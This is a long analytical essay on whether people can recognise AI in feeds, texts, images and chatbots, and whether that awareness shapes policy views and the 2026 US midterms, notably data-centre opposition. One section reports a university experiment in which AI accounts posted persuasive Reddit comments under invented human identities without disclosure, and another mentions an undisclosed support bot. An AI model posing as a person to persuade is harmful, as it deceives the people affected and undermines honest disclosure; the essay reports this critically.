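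The test was also hard because people had to recall an example. If 90% of adults have heard of facial recognition in policing and 75% can't name any government use of AI, then at least 65% have heard of a government use but did not name it. They may not have thought of the police as "the government", or they may have been unable to think of an example when asked. Either way, the 75% should not be read as the share of people who have never heard of a government use.

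### Feeds that leave things out

People can see the posts that a social media feed's ranking system chose but not the ones it left out. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) studied 40 Facebook users and found that 25 of them did not know that Facebook filtered their news feed. Participants often assumed that posts were missing because their friends had decided to exclude them. The argument about invisible AI predicts this failure of attribution, in which people notice an outcome but blame the wrong person for it.

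The study was small and is more than a decade old. People now often talk about "the algorithm", so the share who don't know that feeds are filtered has probably fallen a good deal. But even people who know this can't tell whether a particular friend has stopped posting or the feed has stopped showing her posts.

### Telling AI work from human work

Recognising undisclosed chatbots and AI-made content is a different task, because people have to tell a machine's work from a person's. Researchers can test this by showing people examples of both. If half the examples are AI-made, someone who guesses will be right about half the time.

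Most people do little better than chance at recognising AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews earlier research, including six experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written personal profiles with 50 to 52% accuracy. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Readers of poetry were right 46.6% of the time and preferred the rhythm and beauty of the AI poems. For news, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people in *Can Humans Tell?* and found no reliable difference between their ratings of human and machine articles. With only about two judgements per person, the study is better evidence about people in general than about any one reader.

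Professionals have little advantage in recognising AI-written text in their own fields. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of recognition tests, includes one in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones. In another, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI-written mental health advice from an expert's. The clearest exception is people who use language models for writing every day. In one study, they identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the phrases that gave it away.

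Studies of images disagree sharply. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) found an average accuracy of 54% among 165 people, while *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found 85% among 1,664. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of pictures. Pavão deliberately collected difficult cases, while Kim and Kim used portraits from two generators available in July 2025 without selecting the hardest. Two thirds of Kim and Kim's portraits were also AI-made, so if the 20 that each person saw had the same mix, someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%, still well below 85%. The 85% also applies to the generators of July 2025, and both the software and the public have changed since then.

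People often mistake AI video for real video, and real video for AI. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 36 clips. They recognised 79% of the clips that AI had animated from a still image but only 43% of those it had made from a written description. They also took 36% of the real clips for AI. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), 20 reviewers judged videos of crises. They labelled 60% of the AI videos as generated, but gave the same label to 23% of the real ones.

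These false alarms matter because most of what people see online may still be real. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 1,000 crisis videos in someone's feed are AI-made. At the reviewers' error rates, she would correctly identify about 60 of the AI videos, but she would also mistake about 205 of the 900 real videos for AI (900 × 0.228). Fewer than one in four of the videos she identified as AI-made would be. A politician filmed doing something shameful could exploit this by claiming the video is fake.

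Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, found that 76% of Americans thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people had made pictures, videos and text. Only 12% were extremely or very confident that they could, and 53% were not too confident or not at all confident.

AI should be easier to recognise in conversation than in a finished text, because people can ask it questions. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a version of Alan Turing's test with 284 people. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who used internet slang, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. When they gave it simpler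 instructions to pass as human, interrogators picked it 36% of the time.

How a company sets up its chatbot therefore greatly affects whether customers recognise it. Interrogators whose task was to find the machine also weren't very good at it. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked outright whether they were talking to a human in only 19%. Saying something strange worked better, but few people tried it. People who often used chatbots were not consistently better at spotting one, although they were better at spotting AI-written non-fiction.

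Short tests may make AI look more human than it is, because a longer, less restricted conversation might expose more of its weaknesses. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) makes this objection to an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted briefly with a person or a machine, and recognised the machine 62% of the time. The objection is a good reason to doubt that AI thinks like a person, but it doesn't help customers much, because most conversations with a support agent are also short.

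### A forum that did not know

Participants in all of these tests knew that AI might be present, but nobody had told the customers who wrote to Cursor's "Sam". An experiment on Reddit came closer to ordinary life. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that the comments came from dozens of accounts and that researchers checked them before posting. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that there were more than a thousand comments, and that the bots' invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

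Reddit's chief legal officer said that neither the company nor the moderators knew about the experiment in advance, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers*. The forum has extensive rules and its members come to pick arguments apart, so one would expect someone to notice the AI-generated comments, and perhaps some did. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the researchers decided not to publish their results, which makes it hard for outsiders to find out how many users were suspicious.

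The moderators told the forum about the experiment at the end of April 2025. Within days, Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. The university stood by its approval of the study but had given the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Users only had to be told about the AI-written comments, without learning to spot them, which is an argument for disclosure. But a team that kept quiet might never have faced any consequences.

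### Who recognises AI least

In Pew's 2022 quiz, 53% of people with a postgraduate degree got all six questions right, compared with 14% of those who had not studied beyond high school. So did 52% of upper-income adults and 15% of lower-income adults. Republicans and Democrats did equally well. Men did better than women, by 38% to 23%, but women were more likely to answer "not sure" to every question, so some of that gap may come from men being more willing to guess.

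Older people recognise AI less often in nearly every study. In the quiz, 75% of adults under 30 knew that customer service chatbots use AI, against 45% of those aged 65 and over. In the UK, 84% of people aged 16 to 19 told DSIT that they knew a lot or a fair amount about AI, compared with 9% of those aged 85 and over. Older people also did worse on Kim and Kim's portrait test, which required no vocabulary, and this suggests that the gap is not just a matter of knowing the word "AI". Among people who took the test on a phone, accuracy fell by about 0.6 points for each year of age, or 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65. On a computer, it fell by about 9 points over the same age range. Older people's lower confidence and more limited contact with AI accounted for less than half of the decline on phones.

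Income bears most directly on democratic accountability. When a benefits office uses AI to score claims, most of the people it scores have low incomes, and people with low incomes were the least likely to do well in the quiz. In February 2026, 20% of lower-income Americans had heard nothing about AI chatbots, compared with 4% of upper-income Americans. Quizzes tend to favour people with more schooling, so the real gap in recognition may be smaller than the quiz results suggest. But even a smaller gap would mean that the people public agencies score most are less likely than others to notice the AI.

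### Whether recognition has risen since 2024

The share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 40% in August 2024 to 48% in February 2026, and the share who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% to 44%. Pew has also asked people since 2022 how often they think they interact with AI.

| Pew survey | Several times a day or more | Less often than several times a week |
|---|---|---|
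| December 2022 | 27% | 44% |
| February 2024 | 22% | 50% |
| August 2024 | 27% | 43% |
| June 2025 | 31% | 38% |
| February 2026 | 36% | 34% |

The rise since 2024 may partly reflect more deliberate use of AI rather than better recognition of it. Over the same period, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, although Pew changed the wording of that question. Someone who started using ChatGPT in 2025 would report more contact with AI even if she still did not know what ranks her feed.

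Question order may also have influenced the latest figure. In 2026 Pew added a new question about what type of AI came to mind, and asked it before the question about how often people interact with AI. Many respondents had therefore just been thinking about chatbots, and may have answered the second question with chatbots in mind.

The drop between 2022 and early 2024 is harder to explain, since ChatGPT was spreading quickly. The 2022 survey included the quiz, which may have reminded people of spam filters and playlists if they took it first. Or chatbots may have led people to stop counting older kinds of AI as AI. If so, people could become less likely to recognise AI in a map or a bank letter as it becomes better known. Repeating Gallup's two questions, or Pew's quiz, with the original wording would be the simplest way to find out.

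## Whether noticing AI changes people's political views

Recognising the AI in a map app or a bank letter matters politically only if it changes what people think about how AI is used and governed. Surveys can show that people who know more about AI hold different views, but not that the knowledge caused those views, because people may read up on AI when they are already worried about it. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose at random who encounters AI or learns about it.

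### Working for an algorithm

The most direct test is a field experiment by the political scientists Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv, which King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) summarises. They recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs, and surveyed them three times. In the first survey, in February 2023, workers said whether they supported using predictive algorithms instead of people to decide matters such as police patrols, parole, food stamps and visas. The survey ended with an offer of more work, either cataloguing short texts for $1 or rating the tone of comments for $3. To make workers want the better-paid job, the researchers described it as suited to people who could see the bigger picture.

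Three days later, the workers were told which job they had got and whether an algorithm or a member of staff had chosen them for it. In each group, some got the job they wanted, while others were told that their earlier answers made them less suitable for it. Margalit and Raviv had in fact assigned both the job and the stated decision-maker at random, and everyone then did the same work, reading eight expert comments and rating each from very negative to very positive.

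The comments also varied at random. Some workers read mostly about the benefits of AI, some mostly about its risks, and the rest, as a placebo, about the future of fashion. Four to seven days after the task, an apparently unrelated employer invited the workers to a third survey, which again asked about algorithms in public policy. Of the 2,375 workers invited to do the task, 1,502 completed this survey.

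Workers who believed that an algorithm had assigned their job were less satisfied with the assignment and put in less effort than those with a human boss. When workers could comment on the decision, 44% of the appeals from people with an algorithmic boss mentioned the algorithm, and some complained that it could not know them or might have a bug.

Yet the workers' views on AI in public policy did not change. Margalit and Raviv combined eight questions into an index of support, which probably runs from 0 to 1, judging by the size of the statistical errors. The estimated effects of having an algorithmic boss ranged from 0.001 to 0.010, and none differed significantly from zero. Workers whom the algorithm had turned down for the better job did not become more hostile to algorithms in government. There was no effect immediately after the task either, so the third survey was not just too late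 to detect one.

The experiment was large enough to detect a moderate effect. The estimate of 0.010 was 1.351 times its standard error, so the standard error was about 0.0074 and the 95% confidence interval was roughly −0.005 to 0.025. Reading about the benefits of AI moved the same index by 0.043 to 0.045, well above the top of that range. Inattention doesn't explain the result either. When asked at the end, 73% of workers with an algorithmic boss correctly said that an algorithm had assigned their job, and an analysis that accounted for those who didn't also found no effect.

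### Using a chatbot

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, tested what happens when people use AI themselves, rather than being judged by it. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 working-age UK adults with ChatGPT accounts three short work tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing arguments, and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged a randomly chosen half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

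Using ChatGPT made people like AI more. The ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to think that AI would benefit them and that it did more good than harm. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. They were no more afraid of losing their jobs, but they were more supportive of government retraining programmes. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these participants expected to gain from AI themselves and worried about people who would not.

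Recognising AI may not lead people to demand regulation, because those whom AI has served well may want fewer rules for it. But the experiment is more than three years old, and the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) reports the researchers' caution that people may feel more at risk as companies use AI more widely.

### Why experience stays out of politics

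The political scientist Diana Mutz argued in the 1990s that people tend to keep personal experiences separate from their political judgements unless news coverage or politicians connect the two. Someone who loses her job may see it as her own misfortune until she hears that thousands of others have lost theirs and that a government policy is to blame. Margalit and Raviv think this could explain their result. In early 2023 politicians were hardly arguing about algorithms in government, so a worker who resented being managed by an algorithm had heard nobody connect her experience with the use of algorithms in parole or food stamp decisions.

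They also consider two other explanations. Workers may have made the connection but judged the policies by their effect on society, in which case one person's bad experience on Mechanical Turk is weak evidence. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, likewise expect both self-interest and concern for others to influence attitudes to AI regulation. Alternatively, workers may have drawn a narrower lesson than the questions covered. A worker whom an algorithm has turned down for a job might object to a government department hiring people that way, but not to one using an algorithm to decide where to put street lights.

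These explanations have different implications for invisible AI. If Mutz is right, a borrower who learns that a model refused her loan won't necessarily want new rules on lending, but she might once a newspaper reports that the same model has refused thousands of others. If people judge AI mainly by its effect on society, her own refusal will affect her views less than what she believes happens to everyone. If learning about one use of AI doesn't change people's views on other uses, she may want rules for lenders but have no opinion about AI in police patrols, and a general index of support for AI in government would miss the change.

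All the workers were told from the start whether a person or an algorithm would judge them, so the experiment tested the effects of AI that people already recognised. But the workers with a human boss, like people who encounter invisible AI, believed that a person had made the decision. Comparing them with the workers who had an algorithmic boss suggests that knowing about the algorithm makes little difference by itself.

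But none of the workers found out later that a machine had made a decision they had attributed to a person. Cursor's customers did find out that Sam was a bot, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Feeling deceived may affect people's politics in a way that a plainly labelled algorithm does not. The stakes in the experiment were also low, since the two jobs differed by $2. A family whose benefits an algorithm has wrongly stopped may well react differently.

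### What reading about AI changed

In the same experiment, reading eight comments changed workers' opinions more than having an algorithmic boss did. Compared with workers who had read about fashion, those who read about the benefits of AI were 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who read about its risks were 8 points less likely. Opinion also shifted on using AI to allocate food stamps and site homeless shelters. It barely changed on parole and restraining orders, where workers were most opposed to AI at the start.

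Several checks suggest that the workers were responding to what they had read about AI. Cheerful comments about fashion did not make them more favourable to algorithms, so a good mood does not explain the change. Comments about AI had no effect on their views about background checks for gun buyers or quotas for women on company boards. Workers who were initially sceptical became more favourable after reading about the benefits, while initial supporters became less favourable after reading about the risks. Reading about the risks had little effect on the sceptics, and the positive comments had more influence overall.

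Seven of the eight comments each worker read leaned the same way, so King's College London is too generous in describing what changed people's minds as "new, objective information". The comments were experts' predictions, and the workers had to rate them and explain which was most convincing. The experiment therefore shows that a one-sided set of expert opinions can shift people's views when they are paid to read it closely, and ordinary news may have less effect. Only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT at the time, so people who have since heard years of argument about AI may also be harder to persuade. Margalit himself calls the chance to build support across party lines "perhaps only a temporary one".

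A much larger experiment in three countries found a similar shift towards the message people had read. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation, and the rest read nothing. Among those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows how each statement changed people's answers compared with that group, in percentage points.

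| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses when giving reasons | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant effect |

The statements mostly affected people who initially held the opposite view, whereas in Margalit and Raviv's experiment, reading about the benefits of AI persuaded sceptics and supporters alike. The pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention the most, but it did not make people significantly more willing to sign a Change.org petition about AI. The statements also had little clear effect on which policies people wanted. All three, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for constraints on big technology companies, which suggests that simply raising the subject made people want more rules.

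The effect on policy preferences seems to have faded, though the evidence for this is limited. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later and found no differences between the groups. But if the groups kept their original proportions, the margin of error on the difference between the pessimistic group and those who read nothing was nearly five points, so the survey could easily have missed an effect half the original size. Donald Trump had also been elected and the German government had fallen in the meantime. Still, no experiment described here has shown that information about AI changes political opinion for longer than about a week.

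People can also learn something about technology without changing what they want from government. Haslberger and colleagues describe a series of experiments in which Zhang told people about the risk that automation posed to jobs. This changed participants' beliefs about the risk but not their policy preferences. Haslberger and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gallego and colleagues, in which information about technological risks increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating the people who lose from it.

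### What surveys add

Surveys can compare people who know a lot about AI with people who know little, but this evidence is only correlational. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Support for regulating AI was high in all seven countries. It was higher among people who knew more about AI and among those who thought it risky, even after accounting for age, education and income. Left-right ideology and trust in government made no significant difference to this support.

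Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, with randomly varied features. Proposals that put safety ahead of innovation won 12 percentage points more often. The preference was stronger among people who expected AI to affect them personally. If this expectation makes people want safer AI, invisibility could weaken the demand for safety, because someone who doesn't know a model scored her has less reason to think AI affects her. But the researchers did not randomly vary this expectation, so people may expect to be affected because they are already worried.

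Knowledge was less directly connected with support for regulation in a German survey of 1,506 people from June 2023. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, used the survey to build a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which answers depend on which others. People who looked for information about AI were more likely to have heard of the European Union's planned AI rules, but their support for legal requirements depended mainly on whether they thought those rules were adequate and on which parties they favoured. This conflicts with Lundgren and Tallberg's finding on ideology. The difference may come from the date, the country or the measure, since the German study used voting intention and the later one asked people to place themselves on a left-right scale.

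*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys mainly from North America and Europe and found that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it, though they can be more worried about particular risks or uses. This fits the experiments, in which the effect of information depended on what it was about. A quiz score can't show whether someone learned about AI from an advertisement or from a report on wrongly refused loans.

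Two Swiss surveys suggest that support for AI can also fall as people become more familiar with it. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 people before ChatGPT's release and 1,488 after it, and found that acceptance of AI had fallen. Haslberger and colleagues found the opposite when they had people use ChatGPT. Both results could be right, because between the Swiss surveys people also heard a lot about AI beyond their own experience. A comparison over time can't separate the effect of what they heard from everything else that changed.

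### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have told a random group of people about the AI in their own daily lives and then measured what they wanted from politicians. Mettler and Guardino ran a similar experiment on hidden tax breaks, but they described the policies in general terms rather than showing people their own tax returns.

Eslami and colleagues revealed a hidden algorithm to people whose Facebook feeds it had been filtering. According to Social Science Space, their tool, FeedVis, showed each user two columns, one with every post by the user's friends and the other with only the posts that had reached the user's feed. Participants were astonished at how much was missing. But the study had only 40 participants and examined how people make sense of a feed, so it can't show whether such a discovery changes anyone's politics.

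In a study summarised by Battiston and colleagues, Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of language models performing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected workers' support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for traditional redistribution. However, the workers were seeing what AI could do to their jobs, not discovering AI already in use around them.

A better test would begin by asking several thousand people to log the apps they used and the decisions they received over a week, and to answer questions about how AI should be governed. The researchers would then divide them at random into four groups and return the logs in different forms:

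1. The plain log.
2. The log with every use of AI marked.
3. The marked log, with the name of the company or agency that chose each system and what it was meant to achieve.
4. All of the above, with an account of how the system had treated that person, such as which friends' posts it had left out.

Comparing the marked log with the plain one would isolate the effect of recognising AI. The names would show whether people need to know who is responsible, the traceability that Arnold thought voters required. The personal accounts would show whether the consequences matter more than recognition or traceability.

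A week later, and again after two months, researchers would use an apparently unrelated survey to ask people whether they wanted particular rules on credit scoring or social media feeds, and whom they held responsible. Participants could also send a message to their representative, since merely saying that they support a rule takes little effort. The researchers would repeat Gallup's question about using AI in the past week to check whether the marked logs had changed what people recognised. Existing experiments suggest that marking the AI would have little effect by itself and that the personal accounts would have more, possibly making people more favourable to AI where it had served them well.

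Researchers could mark AI more easily in feeds and maps than in bank or benefits decisions, because a bank or benefits office would have to cooperate before they could tell anyone that a model had scored them. The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose that 64% of the people with the plain log wanted politicians to intervene, and that marking the AI raised this to 68%, the same increase that Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement produced. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold, each group would need about 2,200 people (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.224 ÷ 0.04²), or 8,800 across four groups. If 63% stayed to the end, as in Margalit and Raviv's experiment, the researchers would have to recruit about 14,000, though using people's earlier answers in the analysis would reduce that number.

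## When concern about AI becomes political pressure

People who tell pollsters that AI needs stricter rules create political pressure only if they also act on that view, for example by voting on it, giving money to a campaign or attending a council meeting. Their other concerns compete for the same votes, money and time. Issue salience is the weight people give an issue when they make these choices. A policy can have overwhelming support in polls even when the issue has hardly any salience.

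The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in his 2011 book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* that organised business tends to win when voters pay little attention to an issue. His main case was the law on hostile takeovers in Europe and Japan, which matters a great deal to company managers but very little to most voters. Managers knew far more about the subject than legislators or journalists did, so politicians deferred to them and often left the details to working groups in which business had a strong influence. Once voters start to care, politicians have a reason to defy business, and its expertise counts for less.

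If Culpepper is right, companies should get their way most easily on the uses of AI that voters never notice. American politics in 2026 offers a rough test, because voters were furious about one part of the AI industry and paid much less attention to the rest.

### Wide support for rules, few votes

The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that 81% of likely voters in ten closely contested House districts wanted "regulatory guardrails" on AI, while 8% wanted no regulation. In eight states with competitive Senate races, the figures were 81% and 6%. The institute campaigns for oversight of AI, and few people object to a word like "guardrails", so the exact numbers deserve some caution. But *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and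 federal regulators involved in AI policy.

In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. That share rose by 20 points to 74% among Democrats but fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026, so many people were probably judging whoever was in office rather than the government's competence with AI. Distrust may also discourage political pressure, because people have little reason to petition a regulator they expect to fail.

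Even extreme concern about AI rarely turns into a political priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and included AI. On these rounded figures, about 7% of the people who expected extinction made AI a priority, compared with about 5% of everyone else.

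Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks that a danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compares AI to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022. In one result that fits his view, voters in the AI poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI.

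*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 Pew survey that asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss. Economic issues led with 29%, followed by government ethics and reform with 9% and immigration with 7%. AI fell below 4%, the smallest share Pew listed. In the same survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, compared with at most 33% on each of the other eleven issues. Voters who cared about AI would therefore often have had no party to support on that issue.

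Suppose a legislator's district has 100,000 voters, 81% of them want guardrails, and 6% of those rank AI among their top two issues. If she votes against guardrails, 81,000 voters disagree with her, but only 4,860 (100,000 × 0.81 × 0.06) care enough about the issue for it to weigh much in their vote. Some of the 4,860 would never have supported her anyway, and others will stay with her because of their other top issue. She can ignore them if her seat is safe, but not if she expects to win or lose by 2,000 votes.

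### AI in the November 2026 vote

Estimates of how much AI mattered in the midterm elections range from 3% to 56%, depending on the question. Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) collects several, including an exit poll by NBC News, a voter poll by the Associated Press (AP) and a survey by the polling firm TrueDot. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) adds an NBC poll from October. Most of these polls asked about data centres, the warehouses full of computers that run AI.

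| Poll (2026) | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May to June | AI is one of my top two issues | 6% |
| Daniller and colleagues, July | AI is the issue I most want candidates to discuss | Under 4% |
| NBC News, October | AI data centres are the country's most important issue | 3% |
| TrueDot, October | Data centres are the most important issue in my vote | 3% |
| AP, November | AI data centres are crucial to my vote | About 25% |
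| NBC News exit poll, November | AI and data centres are a crucial or major factor in my vote | 56% |

The high and low figures are compatible because a voter can call many issues a major factor but name only one as the most important. In the exit poll, 90% of respondents called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living.

TrueDot also tested how much the wording mattered. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Only 33% of this half reported an influence. OpenAI paid for the survey and may have welcomed a low number, but that can't explain a 24-point gap between two random halves. Many people will say an issue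 influenced their vote unless the pollster first makes it easy to say that it didn't.

None of the November polls can separate concern about AI from concern about data centers. Lundry gives NBC's category as "AI and data centers", and Reason describes it as "AI data centers". A voter worried about electricity bills and one worried about losing a job to software could both have called it a major factor.

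GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026), written before the vote, quotes an analyst who expected AI to be "background music" that made people more anxious about the economy. That was roughly right about AI in general, but it underestimated data centres as an issue. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Mansoor (2026) reports in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* that all three had promised to halt new construction.

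It is hard to say how many votes this won them, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres by then, so Democrats had less of a contrast to draw. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to raise the subject. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans.

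### A decision that people could reverse

In February 2026, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, approved four rezonings that opened about 546 acres of rural land to data centres. Residents gathered enough signatures to force a referendum on all of them. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but in November about 80% of voters still chose to overturn all four. Wilmington's residents knew which body had made the decision, could see the land it affected and had a legal way to undo it. A loan applicant wrongly rejected by a model may have none of these advantages.

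Similar fights took place across the country. In December, Fortune (2025) reported that voters in Virginia, Indiana, Ohio and Pennsylvania were often managing to keep data centres out of their neighbourhoods. Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, had already linked the issue to Democratic victories in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia that November. Sanders and Schneier wrote in March 2026 that the opposition had so far stayed local. By August, protesters were demonstrating against a planned data centre in Pittsburg, California (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms*, 2026). Candidates in both parties were also distancing themselves from projects that party leaders had courted, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026).

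On 3 November, voters took the restrictive side in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures counted by Bonatesta (2026) in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. In Lundry's broader count, the restrictive side won 46 of 47 measures and about 73% of some 260,000 votes. Besides the Wilmington rezonings, the measures included one in Ashville, Ohio, where voters threw out their village's deal with EdgeConneX for two data centres and a gas plant. Voters in Boulder City, Nevada, refused to open an area of land to data centres, and three measures in Maine imposed six-month halts.

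Ballot measures overstate the opposition somewhat, because towns mostly vote on data centres where opponents have already organised. Nine of Bonatesta's 41 measures also had no legal force. But in exit polls, 76% of voters nationally opposed a data centre in their community.

Visibility is only part of the explanation. American towns control land use, so a company that wants to build a data centre usually has to face hearings and a council vote, and residents can sometimes force a referendum. Banks do not need a council's permission to use a credit-scoring model. If they did, borrowers might organise too. If federal law had exempted data centres from local zoning, their neighbours would have been just as angry but would have achieved much less.

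### Power bills, land and the software itself

Much of the anger was about the data centres themselves. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. The AI would be the same wherever the data centres stood, so opposition that is stronger closer to home is mostly about the buildings.

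The reasons people give support this. In TrueDot's survey, 23% named higher electricity bills as their worry about data centres, 15% the harms of AI, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by four survey researchers, describes an August 2026 poll in which 65% of 1,000 adults opposed a data centre in their community. When the researchers asked people to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life.

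Governments have responded mostly to those complaints. Some governors have halted their states' sales tax exemptions for new data centres, and other states are trying to make data centres pay for their own electricity, use less water and disclose more about their operations, according to PBS News. These measures regulate the site and its supplies but not the computing done there. A building ban could slow AI down by making computing power scarcer, but a ban in one town may lead the developer to build in another.

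Voters were also much less supportive of procedures than of stopping something they could picture. In ten advisory votes that asked more or less directly whether people wanted data centres, the restrictive side averaged 81%. In five votes on general procedures that never mentioned data centres, such as requiring a citywide vote on any large development, it averaged 51%. The one measure that failed, in Harwood, North Dakota, would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. Only 430 people voted there, and five measures are thin evidence. But most proposals for overseeing AI software are also procedures, such as audits and impact assessments, and people may find them equally hard to care about.

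The anger seems to extend beyond land and bills. Brookings describes data centres as "a convenient proxy for major debates regarding the future", and in Inside Climate News' *A New Unifying Issue*, an opponent of data centres says the dispute is really about big technology companies. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited data centres themselves.

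Four researchers argue in Talking Points Memo that Democrats now have an electoral incentive to regulate AI. They may be right, but the incentive does not favour regulating any particular use of AI. A legislator who wants to look tough on technology companies can satisfy most voters who are concerned about AI with a rule on electricity prices, because hardly any of them will check whether she has also acted on credit scores.

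### Where the industry spent its money

AI companies and their executives backed two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

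The largest fight was over AI regulation itself. Alex Bores, a candidate in a Democratic primary in New York, co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most powerful models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result can't show whether voters would have punished a candidate who opposed regulation.

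After the primaries, the industry mostly avoided contested races. Just before the general election, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. This makes sense if the aim is to influence legislation that few voters follow, because the favoured candidate in a safe seat is almost certain to be in Congress when members write it.

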